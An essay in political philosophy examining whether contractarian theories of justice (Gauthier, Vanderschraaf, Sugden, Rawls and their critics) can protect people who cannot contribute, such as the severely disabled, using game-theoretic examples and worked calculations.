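In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and the congenitally handicapped fall outside a morality tied to mutuality. The conflict with common opinion does not trouble him much, because he wants to ground moral constraints in rational choice rather than refine the views people already hold. But his reason for excluding these groups does not apply to everyone in them, since many people with disabilities from birth contribute a great deal. Other contractarians have tried to include more of the people he excludes.

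These beings' inability to make promises does not explain why they fall outside. As Eggers points out, modern contractarians like Gauthier rely on a purely hypothetical agreement, so being unable to consent to a real one need not exclude anybody. An ideally rational representative could speak for an infant as easily as for a confused adult, but would struggle to find something to offer in exchange for the others' restraint.

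Gauthier's condition for standing therefore differs from Hobbes's premise of rough equality. A skilled doctor with no weapons has much to offer in a bargain even though she threatens nobody. Gauthier also expects people who live by cooperative rules to develop feelings that support those rules, and such people may well come to love those who give nothing back. But the helpless depend on those feelings where the bargain does not protect them, much as Hume's creatures depend on people's humanity. Under Gauthier's theory, the farmers would breach no duty owed to the third neighbour for her own sake if they ignored her.

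### Big and Little

Even people who can contribute may not be safe. One critic of Gauthier imagines two men, Big and Little, who can each produce one happy day on their own or get two each by cooperating. But Big, who cares only about his own happiness, can get three by killing Little.

Working with Little doubles what Big could get alone, but Big does even better by killing him. The less useful Little is, the smaller the gain that would lead Big to kill him. If cooperation would bring Big only 1.1 days, he would kill Little for 1.2. In a case like this, a weaker party is protected by being worth more as a partner than as a victim, which is a harder condition to meet than being able to contribute.

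The proviso appears to forbid the killing. Little would be better off if Big did not exist, and Big gains by killing him. The critic replies that the proviso governs only people who intend to cooperate, so it does not constrain Big, who has a better option than cooperating.

Gauthier's own wording gives some support to each side. His central formulation, which Lehning quotes, forbids worsening the situation of "another person" and does not specify that the person must be a cooperator. Gauthier also argues that an ideal actor who did not know which person in society she was would choose the proviso, and she would have to allow that she might be Little. But he also says that people must not have acquired what they bring to the bargain by taking advantage of other persons "or, more precisely, of any other co-operator". The ideal actor's reasoning also assumes at the start that mutual benefit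 is possible. And according to the summary of the chapter on the proviso, rational persons accept it as part of complying with the requirements for cooperation.

The critic is wrong if he means that the wording of the proviso cannot cover Little, since Big could profitably cooperate with Little. But the critic is right about Big's reasons. Big would accept the proviso to secure cooperation, but here that would mean giving up three days to get two. Gauthier himself grants early in the book that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that on his theory that party would have no reason to refrain.

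A defender might answer that other people will refuse to deal with a known killer, which would matter if Big needed them and couldn't hide what he had done. But people who are worth more to Big alive can be confident that he will treat them well, just as shipmates can trust one another after robbing strangers. They would need some further reason to object on Little's behalf, such as affection for him or a use for his work. Little would be safer if he could injure Big badly in a struggle, because both would then gain from a non-aggression pact, which Gauthier also counts as cooperation.

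### From bargaining to Pareto-optimality

In a 2013 article, *Twenty-Five On*, Gauthier gave up the view of rationality behind his theory. According to *Rational Deliberation*, Hurley's review of Gauthier's selected essays, Gauthier used to think that an act is rational only if it gets the agent the most, given what others do. He now thinks that rational agents look for Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. On this view, the act of showing heads to a fellow cooperator in the coin game is itself rational, and not merely the disposition to do so. This partly answers MacIntosh's objection, but it relies on a conception of rationality that an egoist may reject.

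Gauthier's principle for sharing the benefits of cooperation is now maximin proportionate gain, which selects the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a party's proportionate gain as its actual gain above the cooperative minimum, divided by the difference between the cooperative maximum and that minimum. The minimum is the party's payoff when it receives none of the benefits of cooperation, and the maximum is its payoff when it receives all of them. The valley farmer's proportionate gain is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) and the hill farmer's is (25 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10), so each receives half of her potential gain.

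These figures are the same as before because a party's proportionate gain is one minus its relative concession, so maximizing the smallest gain also minimizes the largest concession. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, likewise treats the principle as the old one with a new name and a new justification. He agrees with Gauthier that orthodox rational choice theory cannot justify it.

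The change of justification might still have brought more people in, but it does little for those who add nothing. The bedridden neighbour's cooperative maximum equals her minimum, so there is no potential gain for her to receive a proportion of. Pareto-optimality does not protect Little either. If Big kills him and enjoys three days, any outcome that gave Little more would give Big less. The principle would select two days each if Big already regarded Little as a fellow cooperator. But the argument for regarding him that way is that both parties do better when each looks to their mutual benefit, and Big does not do better.

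The new theory may give grounds for criticising pointless harm. According to Hurley, Gauthier now finds it implausible to call an interaction fully rational if it leaves unused benefits that some people could have enjoyed without making others worse off. Suppose the crew has filled its barrels and a bored sailor fouls the remaining water. If he gains nothing by it, he has wasted water that the islanders could have used without any loss to the crew. Gauthier could criticise him for that, provided that the islanders are among the people whose benefits count. The criticism would no longer apply if leaving the water clean made the crew even slightly worse off.

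Gauthier's later essays also loosen the connection between morality and self-interest. He compares morality to friendship, since someone who keeps promises only for his own benefit is not truly moral, just as someone who helps a friend only for his own benefit is not a true friend. Benefit becomes one source of reasons among several. People could therefore have other reasons to include those who cannot contribute, but an argument from those reasons would lose the great attraction of the original theory, which was that it bound agents whatever they cared about. Gauthier's account of fair shares still depends on contribution. Each person is to have a range of social roles open to her and, in words Hurley quotes, "that share of the joint social product which rewards effective occupancy". Someone who cannot fill any such role would therefore have done nothing for this share to reward.

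## Attempts to protect the weak within mutual advantage

Gauthier accepted that people who cannot contribute fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory, because the people who need justice most would get nothing from it. They call this the vulnerability objection. Several writers have tried to answer it while still holding that justice rests on what the parties gain.

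Hardly anyone contributes nothing, and everyone depends on others for something. As Eriksson explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), the people at risk of exclusion are those who add less to the joint product than they need to take from it, so including them leaves others with less. Likewise, nobody needs to offer anything in return for restraint from a person who could do no harm.

Peter Vanderschraaf thinks the objection depends on an assumption that the theory can drop. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he calls this assumption the Contribution Requirement, under which only those who can and do contribute to the cooperative surplus have a claim to any of it. His book *Strategic justice* (2019) returns to the problem and treats the rules of justice as conventions that let people with partly conflicting interests live together. Each person follows the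 rules because the others will stop restraining themselves toward her if she doesn't. That threat applies to people who could keep the rules and choose to break them. Someone who cannot pursue her interests at all neither keeps nor breaks the rules, so the threat doesn't determine what she should get. Vanderschraaf proposes requiring contributions only from people who can make them.

### The provider-recipient game

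He supports the proposal with a game played over many rounds. In each round, players are paired at random, and one member of each pair, also chosen at random, is the provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. The other player is either an active or a passive recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, which leaves both players with nothing. Economists call this an ultimatum game. A passive recipient can do nothing, so the provider alone decides what to give, as in what economists call a dictator game. Passive rounds represent periods such as infancy, illness and extreme old age, and a player who provides in one round may be passive in the next.

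Suppose the good is 10 units of food. Each player spends a quarter of her rounds providing for an active recipient, a quarter providing for a passive one, a quarter as an active recipient and a quarter as a passive one. Suppose also that food matters more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one, so that *x* units are worth √*x* to whoever eats them. If providers always share half, everyone eats 5 units in every round, which are worth √5, or about 2.24. If providers share only with active recipients, a player eats 10 units when she provides for a passive recipient and nothing when she is passive herself, so her average is lower:

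(√5 + √10 + √5 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.91

Everyone therefore does better under the rule that protects passive recipients. The gain comes entirely from evening out good and bad rounds. If every unit of food were worth the same to the person eating it, both rules would give an average of 5, and no one would have a self-interested reason to prefer either.

A provider still has a reason to cheat a passive recipient, who cannot retaliate, so Vanderschraaf relies on the other players to punish her. A player counts as innocent until she offers an innocent partner less than half, and as guilty afterwards. Providers give guilty recipients nothing, and active recipients reject anything a guilty provider offers, however generous. In the example, a player who keeps all 10 units from a passive recipient gains about 0.93 in that round. From then on she gets anything only when she provides for a passive recipient,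 and her average payoff per round falls from 2.24 to 0.79. Cheating therefore lowers her expected total payoff if the chance of another round is above about 39 per cent.

Passive recipients are therefore safe because anyone who cheats them will later meet active ones. Someone who is passive all her life never makes an offer, so she never becomes guilty, and the rule requires every provider to share with her. Vanderschraaf concludes that a society of self-interested people can extend the benefits of justice to members who will never contribute.

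### People who will never provide

Eriksson accepts that the game shows self-interested people can gain by sharing equally with others who contribute less often than they do, whereas many earlier theories assumed that everyone was much alike. But she denies that the game gives anyone a reason to share with people who are known to be passive for life.

Adding such people to the example shows why. Suppose that 10 people in a population of 100 are permanently passive and that everyone knows who they are. In each round, 50 people are providers, 25 are active recipients, and 25 are passive recipients, including those 10.

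| Rule for providers | Average for the 90 able people | Average for the 10 permanently passive people |
|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Share only with active recipients | 2.12 | 0 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently passive | 2.34 | 0 |

The able people still prefer sharing with everyone to sharing only with active recipients. But they do best if they support one another through bad periods and abandon the ten, who will never support them in return.

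Vanderschraaf did consider players whose luck differs. In one case, a person meets a passive recipient every time she provides, so she gives up the most under a rule of sharing with everyone. According to Eriksson, Vanderschraaf finds that she still gains from this rule, compared with sharing only with active recipients, if she is passive herself more than 29.29% of the time. With square-root utility, if she is passive for a fraction *q* of her rounds and provides in the rest, she gains when √5 is greater than (1 − *q*)√10, which means that *q* must exceed 1 − 1/√2. Eriksson replies that this varies the wrong thing. The hard case is a recipient who is passive nearly all the time, and the calculation does not show why anyone would want to include him.

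Another difficulty is that, by the same calculation, a player who is never passive gains nothing from a rule that protects passive recipients. She may obey it because active recipients would punish her, but she would prefer that nobody had adopted it. The crew is in this position toward the islanders, and a self-interested superintelligence might be in it toward everyone.

Punishment does not solve the problem of the ten. Once everyone treats neglecting them as an offence, each provider has a reason to share with them. But the able people could instead treat only the neglect of one another as an offence, and that convention would sustain itself in the same way. Eriksson remarks that a suitable system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour among self-interested agents. The possibility of punishment therefore does not explain why such agents would set up a system that leaves them with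 less food. They would also lose food by enforcing it, since a recipient who rejects a guilty provider's generous offer goes hungry in that round.

In a later article in Swedish, *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage"), Eriksson (2024) grants that egoists might have two reasons to keep including people who are a net cost. They might be unable to tell who those people are, or it might cost too much to exclude them from hospitals, schools and benefit systems. She thinks both reasons have limited force, because severe disability is often obvious and much of the spending goes to services specifically for disabled people, which a government could easily abolish. Her argument seems right about these services but is less convincing about ordinary ones such as street lighting or policing, which would be hard to withhold from a few people.

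### Sugden's collection for the sick

Sugden reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities took up a collection when one of them fell ill. In his model, one randomly chosen worker is sick in each period, and the others contribute if that worker is in good standing. Workers lose their good standing if they fail to make a contribution they owe, and regain it by making the next one. If the practice is likely enough to continue, each worker does better by paying than by refusing.

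Vanderschraaf in effect adds a few people who fall sick like everyone else but can never pay, and counts them as always in good standing. If there are not too many of them, the practice remains stable and everyone prefers it to having no collection. Sugden nevertheless finds it self-evident that the relationship between the able workers and those who can never pay is not mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid growing out of understandings between pairs of people, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest. No such understanding would arise between a person who can give help and one who never can.

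Sugden thinks the practice could grow to include people who cannot pay. People used to the rule that everyone who is well should pay might easily come to read it as applying only to those who *can* pay. It would also seem inhumane to run a scheme of vital insurance and exclude a few people who cannot meet its terms through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule is in place, it is in people's interest to follow it, and they feel bound by it. Sugden classes the resulting obligation as one of humanity, as Hume would, and sees no problem with that label.

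This is a more plausible account of how real communities come to look after their weakest members than a bargain among egoists. But it relies on habit and compassion, where Vanderschraaf wanted to rely on self-interest. If the able workers reconsidered the rule with only their own interests in mind, they would have a reason to narrow it again.

### Impossible, not guaranteed, or unlikely

Whether Vanderschraaf has answered the vulnerability objection depends on which version of it critics mean. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt 2022) distinguishes the claims that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

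Van Schoelandt thinks the game refutes the charge of impossibility, since a single example is enough. This is correct if "mutual advantage" means that everyone who shows restraint does better than they would if nobody did. In the population of 100, the able people average 2.24 when they share with everyone and only about 1.76 when providers keep everything. Eriksson instead compares sharing with everyone to the best rule available to the able, and by that standard sharing is a sacrifice for them. She adds that Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for building natural rights into the starting point of the bargain, and argues that "contribute if you can" brings in a moral assumption in the same way.

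Vanderschraaf can reply that he claims only that self-interested people *could* agree to share with everyone. But then a society that abandons the ten may meet his general conditions just as well as one that feeds them. As Sugden notes, the theory allows the rules of justice to protect the vulnerable but does not require it. Even if the game shows that an inclusive society is possible, it gives the ten no grounds for calling a society that excludes them unjust.

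Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual-advantage theorists cannot offer a guarantee. They have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. In *The silver bullet*, von Platz (2022) thinks that the objection demands such a guarantee. As he states it, justice requires equal basic concern for vulnerable and non-vulnerable people in all relevant situations, so a game in which the vulnerable receive concern in some situations does not answer the objection.

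Von Platz has the stronger argument in this exchange. Critics can reasonably ask that neglecting the vulnerable count as unjust wherever it happens. A theory that makes vulnerable people's claims depend on which convention a society has settled into cannot meet this demand. It would be unfair to ask mutual-advantage theorists to guarantee that powerful people will behave well, since no theory can ensure that, but this demand is more modest.

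The remaining charge, that protection is improbable, depends partly on facts. Van Schoelandt treats it as a subject for research into the conditions that make inclusion more or less likely, including those that make people vulnerable. Eriksson's point about visible disabilities supports the charge. She also suggests, however, that people may have evolved a general tendency to share because distinguishing the permanently helpless from the temporarily ill was not worth the effort. That might explain why many societies are kinder than her egoists would be, but it would not give a clear-sighted egoist a reason to remain kind.

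Vulnerable people could be guaranteed food and still lack moral standing. Van Schoelandt notes that a society's duty to give them material benefits might be owed only to its able members, just as, on Hobbes's theory, a crew forbidden to rob islanders would owe that restraint only to its sovereign.

Vanderschraaf sees the opposite danger, that the theory may be "too inclusive". He argues that without the Contribution Requirement, a mutual-advantage society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman animals. In his later work, he expects societies to limit these benefits to human beings because that boundary is the most conspicuous. But a conspicuous boundary can still be unfair, since settlers and slaveholders could also easily identify the people they excluded.

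### Insurance, trust and obedience

Other repairs keep the requirement to contribute but try to show that more people meet it. The most successful extends the idea of insurance already present in the game. Eriksson, citing the philosopher Lawrence Becker's *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005), notes that self-interested people might agree to support those who become severely disabled later in life. Suppose that ten people each expect to produce 10 units, and that one of them, nobody knows which, will permanently lose the ability to work. Without insurance, the expected value for each person is 0.9 × √10, or about 2.85. If all ten share the 90 units produced by the nine who can still work, each gets 9 units, worth √9, or 3.

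The person who loses her ability to contribute then has a claim under an agreement she joined when she still had something to offer. Van Schoelandt observes that justice includes fulfilling contracts, so it must require insurers to pay out. He adds that a mutual-advantage theory can easily explain why people do not lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep. In both cases a person keeps her moral standing while she has no power, provided that the others are the kind of people who keep agreements.

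Insurance does not protect someone disabled from birth, because she could never have joined before the others knew she would receive more than she contributed. Her parents might have insured her before she was born, but then her claim would depend on their foresight. The better people become at predicting who will fall ill, the fewer people they will agree to insure on equal terms. If everyone joined before knowing what kind of body they would have, she would be protected, but the bargainers would lack the knowledge of their own advantages that Gauthier assumes they have.

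Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, in *Justice through Trust* (2005), look for a contribution that even severely disabled people can make. According to Eriksson, they suggest that such people can raise the general level of trust in a society by being trusting, which benefits everyone. Eriksson doubts that this benefit would cover the cost of supporting them, since able people can be trusting too. She also thinks it odd to assume that disabled people are especially trusting, when they differ from one another as much as anybody else does.

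The suggestion is more promising if it rests on onlookers' trust. Someone who sees her society abandon its weakest members may wonder how it will treat her when she is old, and become less willing to cooperate. But if the society reliably looks after everyone who has ever contributed, she has little reason to worry about herself. If she still objects to the treatment of people who were never able to contribute, she does so for their sake.

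Another proposal is to count obedience to the law as a contribution, because it allows others to work and trade in peace. Eriksson answers that people will give something in return for someone's obedience only if they would suffer from his disobedience, and the most severely disabled people could do little harm even if they tried. In her Swedish article she calls the result unappetising, because a person's place in society would depend on his ability to blackmail it. Some theorists make the weaker claim that everyone who leaves others in peace has a right to be left in peace. This right would rule out assault and theft, but it would not provide food for a person who cannot work. The others would also still have no self-interested reason to offer peace to someone who could not disturb theirs.

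### Who chooses the scheme

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that whether a person can contribute depends on the cooperative scheme, whereas all these proposals treat it as a fact about the person. People who count as unable to contribute under one way of organising work might contribute a good deal under another. Eriksson gives two examples. A person who can't walk is disabled in a place full of stairs, but much less so in one with ramps. Someone who has difficulty processing complex information may be severely disabled in an office economy and a valued worker where most jobs are physical.

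Suppose nine people can produce 90 units with fast machinery that a tenth person cannot operate. With slower machinery, all ten could work and would produce 88 units. If the nine choose the fast machines, the tenth adds nothing, and a contractarian of Gauthier's kind concludes that he has no claim on the product. But their choice is the reason he adds nothing. If the ten had begun with the slow machines, he would have contributed like the rest.

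This exposes a gap in the theory. Gauthier's rule divides the surplus among those who help to produce it, but nobody can tell who they are until someone has chosen how to produce it. The argument is circular if only contributors may take part in that choice, but if everyone may, the tenth person has a say before he has shown that he can contribute anything.

A contractarian can try to answer Buchanan's point by comparing whole schemes. The nine have 90 units to themselves with the fast machines but would have only 88 with the slow ones, even if the tenth person worked for nothing, so they gain nothing from accommodating him. Eriksson describes the same calculation for ramps, rehabilitation and training, which self-interested people will pay for only if the extra contributions are worth more to them than the cost. This makes the theory consistent, and it will sometimes favour inclusion, since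 many adjustments are cheap and many excluded people are productive. But it gives the nine the right to choose the scheme because they are already the more useful partners. Buchanan's point undermines the idea that people are outside the bargain for purely natural reasons, though it doesn't refute the theory on its own terms.

### Standing through someone who cares

People with a lot to offer may care about someone who has nothing to offer. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, argues from this that contractors can give moral standing to some animals, and he says the same approach covers infants. He takes the distinction between primary and secondary moral standing from Christopher Morris. Beings that can restrain themselves in return for others' restraint have primary standing. Others can have secondary standing if contractors who care about them get the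 other contractors to accept norms that protect them.

Gauthier could not use this device as long as he assumed that the parties do not care about one another's interests. Vallentyne, like Morris, criticises that assumption, and a theory that drops it can include such norms. Suppose the two farmers' bedridden neighbour is the hill farmer's sister. The hill farmer adds 15 units to the valley farmer's harvest, so she can refuse to cooperate unless the valley farmer agrees never to rob or injure her sister, and the valley farmer loses almost nothing by agreeing.

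It would be harder to get the valley farmer to provide food. If the hill farmer asks for 10 units for her sister, the valley farmer can tell her to take them from her own 25. As Eriksson says in her Swedish article, a productive person who loves somebody vulnerable can share his own resources, but he will find it difficult to persuade others that sharing theirs is in their interest. Protecting the weak then falls mainly to those who already care for them. Gauthier was aware that fellow-feeling can expose people to exploitation.

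Secondary standing can still be moral standing, even though the valley farmer makes the promise for the hill farmer's sake, because a duty can be owed to one party and accepted for the sake of another. A father might agree to a rule against hitting other people's children only so that they will not hit his, but a child who is hit could still be wronged under that rule. Cohen thinks contractors can accept norms under which they owe consideration directly to an animal or an infant. He contrasts this with the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva yields compounds for treating diabetes. Contractors might forbid people to destroy these lizards for no reason without owing the lizards anything.

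Cohen's device improves on the others because it could give a powerless being claims of its own. The strength of those claims depends on the being's advocates, and Cohen acknowledges that they may not have enough bargaining power to give the other contractors a reason to agree. Secondary standing can also vary in how many people it binds, what it requires of them and how strictly, and the agreement can change as the contractors change. A child whose parents are rich and well connected might thus have stronger claims than an orphan.

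Feelings other than affection would count too. Moehler, for instance, allows his contractors envy, hatred and other antisocial desires. If a contractor's love for a child can win it protection, another contractor's hatred of the child's family might reduce that protection. A theorist could exclude hatred on the ground that it is a bad reason for harming anyone, but would then be judging the parties' desires by a moral standard that did not come from their agreement.

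Eriksson objects to what such an arrangement does to the people inside it. Severely disabled children may have secondary standing through their parents, but parents usually die first, and not everyone finds a partner or friend to replace them. Someone whose food depends on another person's love cannot safely be bad-tempered, ask to be left alone, or stop loving a carer who mistreats her. The islanders would be in a similar position if one of the sailors took pity on them, because their protection would depend on how much the crew needed him. If he were the only navigator, he could refuse to sail until the crew left half the water, but if he were one deckhand among thirty, the captain could empty the spring and leave him behind.

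## Rawls's removal of bargaining strength

Rawls wanted principles of justice that nobody could shape to their own advantage by being strong or useful. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), he therefore refuses to treat justice as the outcome of a bargain between people who know what they can do to one another.

### Threat advantage

Rawls takes his main example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather neither play. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Luke has more to lose if he does. Because of this threat advantage, Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't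 care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. The same analysis would then let Matthew play as often as he liked.

Rawls comments, "Clearly something has gone wrong." He thinks the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point because it takes people's preferences and circumstances as given, including the fact that drums drown out violins. Gauthier saw a similar problem and used his proviso to cancel gains from threats, but he still let talent affect the terms, whereas Rawls wants to cancel the effects of both threats and talent.

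Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. A conception of justice has to rank conflicting claims. Trial by combat ranks them in a way, since somebody wins. But people accept principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, so the ranking has to depend on relevant facts about persons other than their social position or capacity to intimidate.

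A Hobbesian can agree that people adopt rules to avoid fighting and still hold that the terms of a peace usually reflect who would have won the war. Rawls has no proof against this. He says that he *assumes* threat advantage is not a conception of justice, and he defends such assumptions by the reasonableness of the whole theory. His argument is stronger when he separates justice from stability. A balance of hatred and hostility may be unfair and still last for years because each side expects any change to make things worse.

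### Choosing without knowing one's strength

Rawls replaces the bargain with the original position, in which the parties choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, intelligence, strength, aims or attitude to risk. Each tries to do as well as possible for himself, without benevolence or envy. No one can usefully hold out for better terms, because no one knows which terms would favour him, and a coalition could not tell how to favour its members. Since the parties all have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls treats their agreement as the choice of one person selected at random.

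Suppose two such parties are Big and Little, the men who each get two happy days if they cooperate, though Big gets three if he kills Little. Neither knows which of them he is.

| Rule | Days for Big | Days for Little | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big may kill Little | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Each leaves the other alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They cooperate and share equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rawls thinks the parties would reason roughly as if they were following the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcomes of the three options are 0, 1 and 2, so they choose cooperation, whose worst outcome is 2. Big's strength, which decided the matter in Gauthier's theory, now gives the parties a reason for caution, because each of them might turn out to be someone weaker than Big.

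With these numbers, a gambler would make the same choice, since cooperation also has the highest average. But if killing Little were worth five days to Big, the average under the first rule would be 2.5, and a gambler who thought himself equally likely to be either man would permit the killing. The economist John Harsanyi, who started the bargain from threats, also used a veil of this kind and reached a utilitarian theory. Ignorance stops Big from exploiting his position, but Rawls needs further premises to protect Little when Big has enough to gain. He argues that the parties have no sound basis for estimating odds, and he ranks basic liberties, which include the integrity of the person, above any economic gain.

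The same reasoning changes how people divide what they produce. The parties begin with equal shares, because nobody can expect more and nobody has a reason to accept less. They then allow inequalities that leave everyone better off, which gives those who gain least a veto. This leads to the difference principle, under which inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Gauthier's two farmers grow 100 units together and divide them 75 to 25. Rawls would start from 50 each. If higher pay led the valley farmer to raise the total to 125, Rawls could accept a division of 70 to 55, but not 80 to 45, because the other farmer would then get less than 50.

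The valley farmer could grow 60 units alone, so she may ask why she should settle for 50. Rawls answers that nobody deserves their natural talents, and that talented people, like everyone else, depend on a scheme of cooperation that others will join willingly only on reasonable terms. The point about cooperation would hardly persuade someone who could manage alone, and would not persuade the crew at all. Rawls adds that these remarks are not, strictly speaking, his argument, which proceeds from the original position. But once the veil lifts, Big knows who he is. Rawls relies on Big's sense of justice to make him comply, and does not prove that complying will benefit him.

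Rawls designed the original position mainly for the institutions of a single society, and the islanders share none with the crew. However, he thinks the parties would also adopt natural duties, which hold between all persons whatever their institutions or past dealings. He remarks that a promise not to kill someone is normally "ludicrously redundant". On his view, the crew owes the islanders restraint even if nobody has promised anything, whereas Hobbes thought there could be no injury without a covenant.

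The veil protects people only when the person choosing might turn out to be one of them, so it does not protect later generations. The parties know that they are contemporaries, and they could agree to save nothing for later people, who can do nothing to them in return. Rawls therefore has to add that the parties care about their descendants and must choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

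### Points inside a circle

In section 77 of the book, Rawls says that the beings with a claim to justice are moral persons. They can form a conception of their own good and acquire a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. These are the beings who could take part in the original agreement.

Rawls argues that people who have these capacities to different degrees still have equal standing, and that everyone who reaches the minimum has the same basic rights. In his view, moral personality is a range property, like being inside a circle. In a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 from the centre and a point 0.9 from it are both inside, and neither is more inside than the other. Rawls treats an exceptional sense of justice as a natural asset like any other talent. It may qualify someone to be a judge, and the difference principle governs what she earns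 as one, but it gives her no greater liberty than anyone else.

Rawls thinks people overlook this possibility because they assume that justice must maximise something. If the aim were the greatest total satisfaction, small differences in people's capacity for satisfaction could justify unequal rights. Under a theory that does not maximise, we have no need to look for such differences.

The threshold is also low, since the potential for a sense of justice is enough. An infant who will ordinarily develop one already has full protection, and so does an adult who has temporarily lost hers. The farmers' bedridden neighbour easily meets the threshold. Hume's powerless creatures probably would too, since they are rational and resent ill-treatment. Rawls calls moral personality sufficient for equal justice and leaves open whether it is necessary, though he thinks it would be unwise to withhold justice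 from anyone for lacking it. He admits that people permanently without it "may present a difficulty". He says animals have a claim to compassion, but doubts that a contract theory can naturally include them.

### Who has a representative

On this account, strength affects neither the terms of justice nor who has a claim to it. But Rawls also describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and borrows Hume's list of the conditions under which questions of justice arise. One is that people are similar enough in physical and mental powers that "no one among them can dominate the rest". Big can dominate Little, so if justice really requires this condition, questions of justice do not arise between them, and the parties never choose a rule for their case.

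Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, argues that Rawls does not need the condition. Gauthier needs something like it, but Rawls's parties do not know how able they are, so it must be rational for them to agree whatever their relative abilities turn out to be. She seems right. Rawls omitted the condition from his later *Political Liberalism* (1993), though she allows that he may have done so only for brevity.

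Rawls kept a related assumption. In *A Theory of Justice* he supposes that everyone's needs and capacities fall within the normal range, and in *Political Liberalism* that all citizens are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He wanted to settle the central case before turning to harder ones, which he feared might distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, argues that the assumption covers children, who will cooperate later, and old people, who already have. It also covers a wheelchair user who could work in a building with ramps. It leaves out people who could not take part even in a society that did all it could to accommodate them, such as some of those with severe brain or spinal injuries.

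Some of these people have both moral powers and so are among those owed justice, yet nobody in the original position chooses on their behalf. They lack the ability to contribute, as did the bedridden neighbour in Gauthier's bargain.

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought this confusion was fundamental to Rawls's theory. According to *Someone Else's Shoes*, the London Review of Books' review of Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry found two arguments in Rawls, as he had in Hume. One is Glaucon's argument that people gain by cooperating. The other is that justice is what people would accept from an impartial standpoint. Barry wanted to keep only the second. He argued that if natural misfortune is morally arbitrary, severe disability is the clearest example, and it is "quite bizarre" to treat disabled people as a special difficulty for a theory of justice.

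Barry's diagnosis explains much of the text, but Rawls and Gauthier mean different things by "mutual advantage". Rawls measures advantage from an equal division, and Gauthier from the disagreement point. The hill farmer's 25 units are an advantage by Gauthier's measure, because she could grow only 10 alone, but not by Rawls's, because she would have 50 under equality. Rawls's use of the phrase therefore doesn't reintroduce bargaining power into the terms. Barry's criticism is more damaging on the question of who gets a share at all.

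Eva Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), objects to postponing the question. "Dependency must be faced from the beginning," she writes in a passage that Stark quotes, because it affects how a whole society has to be organised. People who cannot look after themselves need carers, and Kittay argues that Rawls's assumption also hides these carers' claims. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), attacks the Kantian side of the theory as well as the Humean one. She points out that some people with severe mental disabilities will never draw up a plan of life or grasp an abstract principle, but are capable of complex forms of reciprocity. According to *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, she reads Rawls as not considering people with cognitive disabilities at all until the stage when legislators make particular laws. By then the parties have chosen the basic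 principles.

Stark, who defends Rawls, gives the best argument against postponing the case of people who can't produce. Rawls holds that principles are legitimate only if they are justifiable to everyone who must live under them, and he shows that they are justifiable by asking what those people's representatives would choose. Solving an easy case first and extending the solution is often sensible, but it fails here because the choices made for productive people don't show what representatives of people who can't produce would choose.

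### Including people who cannot contribute

The obvious remedy is to drop the assumption and let the parties consider that they might be severely disabled. But if the difference principle measures people's positions by income and similar goods, it ignores that a disabled person may need far more of them to live equally well, as the economist Amartya Sen objected. If it measures how well people's lives go, it might require a society to spend almost everything on tiny improvements for the worst off. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of medical procedures that barely keep people alive and reduce everyone else to poverty.

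In her 2007 article, Stark looks for a position between these results. Rawls has the parties first choose principles and then, with the veil partly lifted, a constitution. Stark keeps his assumption at the first stage and drops it at the second, where the parties set a guaranteed social minimum. Knowing that they might be unable to work, they would make this minimum as high and comprehensive as the difference principle allows.

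*An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* defends this proposal against several critics but finds a gap in it. Rawls judges whether a minimum is adequate by what people need to function as cooperating citizens. That standard cannot apply to people who will never be cooperating citizens, and Stark offers no other. The order of the stages is also a weakness, because disabled people get a representative only after others have limited what she can ask for. If the difference principle covers only people who work, for example, a transfer that lowers the income of the poorest workers seems to violate it, however badly the recipient needs the money.

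Stark's 2009 article is more convincing because it gives up this order of priority. She reads Rawls's principles as the half of a theory that covers fair terms among people who can contribute. The other half would set out what a society owes to people who depend on others, and both halves might need drastic revision once they were complete. She also explains how being unable to contribute can change the kind of claim a person has without lowering his status. Neither a truck driver nor a day-care worker can demand that institutions favour her kind of work, but a person who can do no work may still demand that institutions recognise his needs. This answers the charge that Rawls must give such people nothing, though the second half of the theory still has to be written, and Stark concedes that it would cover only those who have the moral powers.

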